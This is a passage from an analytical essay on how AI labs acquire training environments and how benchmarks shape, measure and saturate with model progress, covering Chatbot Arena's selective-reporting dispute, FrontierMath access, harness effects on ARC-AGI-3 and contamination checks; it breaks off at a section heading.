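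Other labs have to imitate these products or reach an agreement with their owners. Google has tightened the limits on automated collection from Gmail, which makes it harder for others to build a realistic copy. Amazon blocks most outside AI agents from its shop and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. But some owners cooperate. Anthropic partners with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI partners with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks, though the terms are not public.

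Usage data helps less with skills that models do not yet have. People mostly ask for work that a model can already do reasonably well, so the records contain few good examples of much harder work. A lab that wants its models to do the work of a new profession still needs experts to write tasks.

In science, labs may have to run experiments to create the data. Periodic Labs, a start-up, is building a physical laboratory in which the results of experiments serve as rewards for a model. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, compared with Mechanize's $2,400 of compute for a coding task. Labs will therefore collect this kind of data slowly. A rival would have to repeat the experiments or buy the results, and labs that choose different experiments may build models that are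 good at different things.

### How long a data advantage lasts

Purchased environments seem to spread fairly quickly. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, a few leading American labs pay very large sums for new environments, and the labs just behind them, often in China, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. He thinks people who explain Chinese progress mainly by distillation overlook this trade.

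Other reports support his claim about the trade, but not his claim about the discount. Contrary Research says that the six leading Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to RL environments explains much of the improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. The claim about improvement is their judgement, since neither lab has published a comparison of training with and without the purchased tasks.

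Exclusive contracts should slow the spread. Kourabi and Patel say that most specialist environment companies sell to labs on exclusive terms, which seems at odds with Lambert's account of resale. Both can be true if exclusivity expires or if the resale comes mainly from other vendors. An exclusive contract also covers only one vendor's version. More than 35 companies make RL environments, and another can build its own imitation spreadsheet with similar tasks.

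An old task can still be valuable to a lab that is behind. When the leading lab's model solves a task in most attempts, that lab has little more to gain from it, but the task may be at the right difficulty for a weaker model. The leader therefore loses little if the vendor resells it. To stay ahead, the leader needs a steady supply of harder tasks, so last year's collection is of limited help.

Labs behind the frontier also get less out of the same purchase. At Mechanize's estimate, training on 50,000 tasks would take $120 million of compute, whatever the lab paid for the tasks. Z.ai's entire research and development compute came to $183 million in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. A lab with less compute can make fewer attempts per task, but it will then learn less from the hard tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier tend to prefer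 training on finished solutions, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

The first lab to buy an environment may keep another advantage. Kourabi and Patel describe how labs save the records of their models' attempts and use them in the middle stage of training for later models. A lab that buys the same environment a year later does not get those records and has to generate its own.

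Lambert expects the leaders' advantage to grow as they move from coding into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. GitHub holds an enormous amount of public code, but these professions have no public equivalent, and the work often depends on specialised software. He thinks Chinese labs can keep up where an environment can reproduce a well-known benchmark, but that open-weight models will struggle in the newer fields. He acknowledges there is very little evidence about how models compare in those fields.

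Governments could make purchased data more exclusive by restricting its export. Contrary Research notes that American companies can sell training data to Chinese labs without facing export controls like those on chips. Similar controls on data would cut off a source that trailing labs now use. They would also increase demand for Chinese vendors, and local investors are already trying to establish ones that charge less.

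## Do benchmarks drive progress or only measure it?

Benchmarks shape progress as well as measure it. Developers use them to choose between training methods and decide which skills to work on, and also as templates for new training tasks. It is largely unknown how much slower progress would have been without them. When developers target a particular test, their models' scores on it can rise a lot while scores on other tests rise less or not at all. But scores on very different tests have also risen together, which suggests models are improving more generally.

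### Three ways a benchmark could cause progress

A benchmark lets many teams compare changes on one scale. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, did this for image recognition. Its makers ran a yearly competition, which a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. Every team had worked on the same photographs, so the result was hard to dismiss, and many researchers switched to neural networks. But ImageNet also supplied more than a million photographs for training, so AlexNet's success doesn't show what a test alone would have achieved.

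Inside a company, developers use the same kind of scale to settle everyday choices, as they did for Olmo 3. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture on post-training, Lambert says that benchmark numbers determine every training choice in his course.

A benchmark is useful only for detecting differences larger than its random error. If a model answers half of a test's 500 questions correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. With 50 questions, it is about 7 points. A team using the smaller test will miss many real improvements of a few points and keep some changes that raised the score only by chance. A larger or less noisy test can therefore speed up research directly.

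Benchmarks may also direct money and effort. Lambert estimates that the industry's testing focus shifts every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT's release, testing focused on chat, mathematics and simple code, and through 2025 it moved to complex coding and other work with software tools. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes how developers turned to mathematics once coding benchmarks began to saturate, first with school problems and then with olympiad questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math team gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data.

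This sequence doesn't prove that the tests caused the investment. Lambert also teaches that popular benchmarks reflect the training practices of their time. Researchers often write a test for a skill when models are just beginning to acquire it, and companies may invest in the skill for the same reason.

The most direct way to improve a model with a benchmark is to train it on tasks in the same format. In SWE-bench, a model must fix real bugs reported on GitHub, and the project's own tests check each fix. SWE-rebench has coding tasks in nearly the same format, and developers can train models on them. According to a conference report by AI Engineer (2026), companies can similarly use one set of tasks first to choose between existing models and then to train a new one.

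### Yao's argument that defining problems now matters more

In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) argues that benchmarks used to contribute less than methods. The AlexNet paper has more than three times as many citations as the ImageNet paper. The transformer paper has over 160,000 citations, while the report behind its main translation benchmark has about 1,300. Yao thinks methods were harder to invent than benchmarks and useful for more purposes. Citations are weak evidence of how much each contributed, because they record what researchers credit, which may differ from what their work depended on.

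Yao believes the balance has now changed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A general recipe of language pre-training, more data and compute, and reasoning before acting now works on a wide range of tasks.
2. A new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without aiming at that task.
3. The same recipe also solves harder benchmarks of the familiar kind, and does so sooner each time.
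4. These successes have had little economic effect, because benchmarks differ from real work.
5. Deciding what to train models for, and how to measure it, therefore matters more than inventing ways to train them.

He gives two examples of how benchmarks differ from real work. Most run without human involvement, while a customer service worker has to talk with the customer throughout. They also treat tasks as independent, while a software engineer gets better at fixing a program as she comes to know it. A developer who invents a good way to give models memory will see no benefit on a test where every task starts afresh, which is a convincing example of how a missing test can hold back a method.

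Yao's own history also contains a counterexample. OpenAI built Gym, a standard set of games for reinforcement learning, then World of Bits and Universe, which were meant to turn the internet and the computer into a game. OpenAI had defined its problems and could score the results, but its agents never came close to mastering web navigation. Yao thinks they lacked the general knowledge that language pre-training later provided. In 2019 he trained a language model to play text-based games, but it took millions of steps to improve at one game and could not transfer what it had learned to another. Evidently, good problem definitions can be of little use for years if models are too weak to learn from them.

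The second premise is the hardest to check, because companies rarely disclose which tasks they train on. OpenAI's reported purchase of hundreds of website copies suggests that much of a general model's improvement may come from training on deliberately chosen tasks. If so, the recipe is less general than Yao supposes, but his conclusion is stronger, since someone has to define all those tasks. The pattern described in the fourth premise could instead arise because companies need years to reorganise their work around even a very useful model.

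Yao makes a good case that better problem definitions are worth more than they used to be, but no measurement shows that they are worth more than better training. They also don't necessarily give a company a lasting lead, because a published benchmark helps every developer. Only private tests can give one company an advantage. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* suggests that large labs probably have private tests based on how people use their models.

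### Wei's claim that ease of checking predicts success

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. It takes seconds to propose a new diet and years to find out whether it is healthy.

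Wei's main premise is that a neural network learns most when it receives many reliable signals in a short time, as it can from tasks that are easy to check. He adds that developers have optimised virtually everything they could measure. He concludes that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the best predictor of what AI can learn to do.

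Wei calls a task "easy to check" when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once and the result correlates closely with the solution's quality. It also helps if the check can rank attempts instead of only passing or failing them.

This would mean that benchmark authors help cause progress, because preparation can make a task easier to check. A mathematics problem becomes easy to check once someone has written the answer key, and a programming problem once someone has written thorough tests. On Wei's account, whoever does this has already built much of a training environment.

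His evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he observes that a benchmark that didn't meet these conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so we can't tell from them whether models learn such tasks more slowly. A fair test would compare easy- and hard-to-check tasks that are equally difficult for people and have received similar effort from developers.

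Early language models don't fit Wei's law well. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes them as good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries, but bad at programming, mathematics and basic reasoning. Yet programming and mathematics are much easier to check than gift ideas. The amount of good text on the web explains this early pattern better. The law fits the later period, when developers used automatic checks to train models by trial and error, and programming and mathematics improved quickly.

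Wei's claim also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and asks a model to find them from the product. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers find the primes in a reasonable time. A model that never guesses correctly gets no reward to learn from, and a nearly correct guess doesn't help it find the answer. Wei can exclude such problems as impossible to solve, but a forecaster would need to know in advance which ones to exclude.

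The law is most useful for single problems that people want solved for their own sake. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve works on this kind of problem by generating and checking many guesses. It doesn't matter if the system overfits, meaning that what it learns works only for that problem. Overfitting defeats the purpose of a benchmark, though, because its questions stand in for a wider skill.

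### What access to Chatbot Arena was worth

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model gives each model a strength π, so that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The leaderboard converts these strengths into points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

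*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these comparisons. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper found that some companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for images, and Google tested ten in early 2025.

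Picking the highest of many scores favours models that scored well by chance. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both cases, so chance could explain both gaps.

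The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated it with a simulation, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

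A rough calculation supports LMArena's position on the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is typically 2.25 standard errors above the average, so the best of 50 equally good models would typically score about 14 points too high. Gains of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differed in how much voters liked them.

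LMArena regards such real differences as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also points out that any gain from luck disappears as new votes come in. That is a reasonable defence of the final scores, but when a company uses the leaderboard to compare its models, the results can influence which one it releases. Whether that influence counts as progress depends on how well the votes reflect what people need from a model.

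The software developer Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply ignored the problem of selective publication. If companies can hide their low scores, he argues, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the public loses evidence of how reliably they build good models. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and applies to everyone. For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena has kept a public log of changes to its methods since September 2025.

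Companies also get data from the leaderboard. A company that serves its own model can record every prompt users send it, while developers whose models run on someone else's computers can often request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Another 8.9% went to 41 models whose developers also release their training data and code. LMArena criticised the 8.9% figure for leaving out open-weight models and put the share for all open models at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues' two groups received together.

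Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure how much Chatbot Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues further trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy got the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

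| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's headline gain of 112%. LMArena replies that this was not a result on Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. ArenaHard results correlate closely with the leaderboard's, so the experiment probably indicates an advantage on the leaderboard too, but we can't calculate from it how many points that advantage is worth.

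Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to the leaderboard. MMLU is a narrow test of that claim. Training on real users' prompts could make a model better at answering requests without teaching it more facts, and its MMLU score would not reflect the improvement. A second benchmark of open-ended requests written by people who don't use Chatbot Arena would have tested the claim better.

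### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

A company can help create a benchmark that is later used to test its models, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models but could not share the material without OpenAI's written permission.

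Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement. Under its contract, Epoch AI could not publicly name OpenAI without permission, which it received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI has since acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the comments on a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even without training on them, a company with the answers can gain an advantage by privately scoring each candidate version of a model and keeping the best one, as developers do with any other test. OpenAI has said that it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

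Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's own test than OpenAI had announced. This isn't good evidence that OpenAI misused its access, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time per problem, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

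Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows a better test, with results on 48 later and harder problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of them and their solutions, but not to the other 20. In at least one of two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 unseen problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, a gap at least this large in favour of the unseen problems would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

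The comparison shows no sign that OpenAI's access to some of the problems raised GPT-5 Pro's score, though eight solved problems are too few to reveal a modest effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro. Having a hard test early may still have helped OpenAI's researchers choose between training methods. That would raise scores on both seen and unseen problems, so this comparison could not detect it.

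### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

If developers only learned to pass particular tests, a model's score on one benchmark would say little about its score on another. Ho and colleagues found a strong connection. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

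Summarising each model's capability as a single number works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. The capability number also predicts the results of METR, an organisation that rates AI models by how long people need for the tasks the models can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the two measures on about 60% of the models that had both, then checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with 75% for a line based on a single science benchmark.

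But Ho and colleagues assumed a single factor, so the good fit doesn't prove that one general ability exists. Newer models do better on nearly everything, and any two scores that rise over time will be correlated. If companies trained separately for each of the 38 benchmarks every year, one number might still fit the results well. This objection is serious because companies have an interest in all of these tests. Lambert describes developers building training environments that mirror the tests in a popular index of about ten benchmarks.

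The formula's errors differ by company. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. General ability alone would not produce these differences, and Ho and colleagues treat them as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google more into images.

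Tests that few developers prepare for should help show whether models have improved broadly or only on targeted benchmarks, but the results are mixed. Lambert noted in April 2026 that open-weight models were far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks unlike those that developers usually train for. He also found them unexpectedly strong on many other obscure tests, and he rejects the idea that Chinese labs keep up only by overfitting. But he cites Gemini 3 as a model with excellent scores that few people used for work with software tools. Most plausibly, models have improved broadly and targeting has added further gains on popular tests.

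### How to separate cause from measurement

Researchers could measure the effect of publishing a benchmark by writing twice as many tasks as needed, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. Suppose frontier models score 20% on both halves at first, and two years later score 70% on the published half and 50% on the secret half. Publication would account for the 20-point difference, though some of it might come from contamination, where models have seen the answers in training.

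The 30-point rise on the secret half would be harder to interpret, because it could come from general progress or from training on tasks that developers copied from the published half, which would also help with similar secret tasks. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary which skills have a public benchmark. They could choose twenty skills that no benchmark covers, publish tests for a random ten, and track progress on all twenty with secret tests in a different format. If models improved faster at the ten skills with published tests, the benchmarks would have caused real progress.

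Keeping the tests secret would be difficult, because anyone who runs a test on a company's servers sends the company the questions. The researchers could use each set of questions only once or limit the study to open-weight models that they run themselves. They would also need to test enough skills to average out the large differences in how fast models learn each one.

Developers could study the value of a common scale more quickly. The Olmo 3 team found that different tests led it to choose different blends of training data. Developers could train a full model on each blend and score all the models on a separate set of tests to see how much the choice of test affects the final result. Adding a blend chosen without any tests would show roughly how much having a benchmark helps.

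## What does benchmark saturation show?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Several tests on which frontier models first scored very low have become saturated in little more than a year. Much of the rise is real improvement, but scores also go up when developers train for a test, models have seen the answers, the software around the model improves, or someone corrects faulty questions. Developers can keep making progress well after saturation has made it hard to measure, because they have other ways to find out whether a change helped.

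### How fast recent tests filled up

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), which is three of the 48 private problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new model. By then Epoch AI had corrected the test and cut it to 43 problems, two of them public, so the claim probably means 40 of the 41 private ones, or 97.6%.

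The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. ARC Prize reported that the winner of the foundation's 2025 competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner scored 91.25%, as does the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

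ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple games without explaining the rules or the goal. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al.) reports that the best verified model scored 0.51% at the launch in March 2026.

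| Benchmark | Early score | Latest score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026, corrected set | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition winners | 24%, November 2025 | 91.25%, December 2026 | 13 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.51%, March 2026 | 81.2%, December 2026 | under 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, developer's own software | no launch score | 100%, December 2026 | – |

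The 2026 ARC-AGI-2 winner used open-source AI without internet access, so that row tracks a competition and not the strongest commercial models.

A test can be just as uninformative when scores are near the bottom of its range. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. A model can get better at exploring unfamiliar games and still complete almost no levels, so several generations may score near zero before the score rises sharply.

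### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn largely from developers' own reports and highly cited papers. For each one they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error that chance alone would produce:

S = exp(−(gap / SE)²), where SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

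Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores and n is the number of questions. S is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an S of at least 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. The ordinary formula divides the variance by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide it by √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, their formula gives an S of 0.80, which counts as highly saturated. The ordinary formula gives an S of 0.01, and the gap between the two models is statistically significant by the usual test. Switching to the ordinary formula leaves only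 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five categories, but barely changes their ranking. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

S also does not measure whether the scores are high. If the best model solves two of 68 problems and the fifth-best solves none, S is 0.78. Akhtar and colleagues call a cluster of low scores stagnation and a cluster near the top of a test saturation, but their index cannot distinguish the two.

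About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. Tests written by experts also seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

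The most surprising finding is that benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones. But the sample included only four private benchmarks, so an effect would probably have had to be very large to be detected. Keeping questions secret also can't stop models from improving at the skill being tested, though it can rule out some other explanations for a high score, such as training on the test questions.

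### Software around the model

A harness is the program that shows a model each screen of a game, collects its move and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness has shifted scores more than most new models have.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

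Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. They report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same weights have scored 13%, 38% and 95%. The 95% figure is the least reliable, because ARC Prize has not verified it and anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. Zeng and colleagues also reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result.

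ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on non-public games. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing long histories.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
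|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. Many news stories compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's launch coverage did the same, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

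Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, while OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%.

The adapter score is the better guide to what a customer will get, because customers usually run a model with its developer's software. The Standard score is more useful for judging how much a new training run achieved, because only the model changes on that harness. Astra's 55-point rise there can't be due to better software.

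Low scores also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and traced their scores of under 1% to three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI's later experiment suggests that some of these errors occurred because the harness repeatedly erased the model's reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in that explanation, but the score tripled in the experiment, which supports it.

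Tools can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, ChatGPT Agent, the only model compared that had a web search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

### Targeted training and contamination

A model can also reach a high score by learning little except the test. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It is about one four-hundredth the size of the larger Olmo 3, yet it scored well above the winner of the 2025 competition, although the two scores come from different sets of puzzles and are only loosely comparable. A network that small is unlikely to have much general ability, so such a score probably does not require it.

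Contamination is harder to detect because developers rarely publish their training data, but it sometimes leaves traces. ARC's puzzles are grids of digits, which people see as colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the right colours for the digits even though no one had mentioned colours to them. Their training data evidently included ARC data. This doesn't mean it included the answers to the private puzzles, but familiarity with the format alone may help.

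A stronger check is to repeat the comparison between FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and could not see, using newer models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could see, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, where Epoch AI holds back only some of the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

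OpenAI's access to some of the problems can't fully explain Astra's 98%, if that score covers the whole private set and the access has not changed. Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the old Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. It removed seven problems from the test in June 2026, so at least 13 of the withheld problems remained. Astra missed at most one problem, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. OpenAI may still have seen the questions when earlier models were tested on its servers, but it would have had to work out the answers.

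Targeted training is much harder to rule out. A company can commission hundreds of problems in the style of FrontierMath, or dozens of unexplained games like those in ARC-AGI-3, without ever seeing a test item. Only some of what the model learns will be useful elsewhere, and the score doesn't show how much. The best evidence comes from results on quite different tests, which have tended to rise together.

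### Faulty questions and false ceilings

Models also fail some questions because the questions are flawed. Akhtar and colleagues summarise OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software bugs. Many of the tasks that models failed most often had tests that were too narrow or too wide and so rejected correct solutions.

Suppose a model is given a bug report about a program that should refuse negative prices. With a narrow test, a fix that refuses them would still fail if its error message didn't exactly match the original programmer's. A wide test might check a second feature that the programmer added the same day but that isn't in the bug report.

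Because of faults like these, even a perfect programmer could not score 100%, while a model that has seen the original fix in training can pass by reproducing the error message. OpenAI's audit found that scores increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the projects behind the benchmark, so the last few points before saturation may have measured exposure more than skill.

FrontierMath had even more faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In January, Epoch AI had already found faults in two of the 48 Tier 4 problems, each worth about two percentage points of the score. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade earlier models' answers.

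Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40%, so a model could normally score at most about 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was therefore about 63% of that maximum. By this estimate, repairing the test accounts for 25 points of the 60-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Astra.

Benchmark errors also misled people about what models could not do. Epoch AI used many repeated attempts to estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach, and 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems. This apparent limit was largely due to errors in the answer key. In the easier tiers, 43% of the problems had errors, so even a perfect mathematician would have struggled to score far above 57% on them.

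### Comparing models that share no useful test

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by linking old benchmarks to new ones. It uses the S-shaped formula described earlier, which predicts a model's score from the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose the curves of an old test and a new one both have a steepness, α, of 3, and the old test has a difficulty of 1. Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is also 1. Model B scores 95% on the old test, which puts its capability at 1.98, and 10% on the new test, which puts that test's difficulty at 2.71. Model C takes only the new test and scores 60%, so its capability is 2.85. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but model B's two results put them on the same scale, where C's capability is 1.85 higher than A's.

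The formula would fit equally well if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its α at 1. On this scale, frontier models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The links are weakest near the ends of a curve. If model B scored 97% on the old test instead of 95%, its estimated capability would rise by 0.18, while the same two-point gain would raise model A's by only 0.03. A few faulty questions can therefore badly distort the estimate for a model near the top of the curve.

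Epoch AI, whose current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, rescales the scores to limit this problem. Random guessing counts as 0%, so a raw score of 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%. On tests with a known error rate, the highest attainable score counts as 100%.

Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the results lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Epoch AI also uses each model's best score across several settings, so the index reflects some of the harness effects. ARC-AGI-3, where those effects are largest, is not among the 59 benchmarks.

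Saturation has also affected METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure the horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it succeeds. If the model completes most of even the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data.

Small errors in measured success rates then cause very large errors in the estimated horizon. If a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks, extending an S-shaped curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 48 hours. If it completes 74% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the same method gives about 135 hours. With only a few tasks of that length, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

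Frontier models were bound to reach a time horizon of 16 hours soon. Ho and colleagues converted capability (C) into a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which gives about three hours for GPT-5. A 16-hour horizon corresponds to a capability of 3.10. With capability rising by 0.55 a year, the frontier would have reached that level about ten months after GPT-5, in mid-2026. METR's horizons are now one of the inputs to the ECI, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it used to be.

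### Whether exhausted tests slow progress

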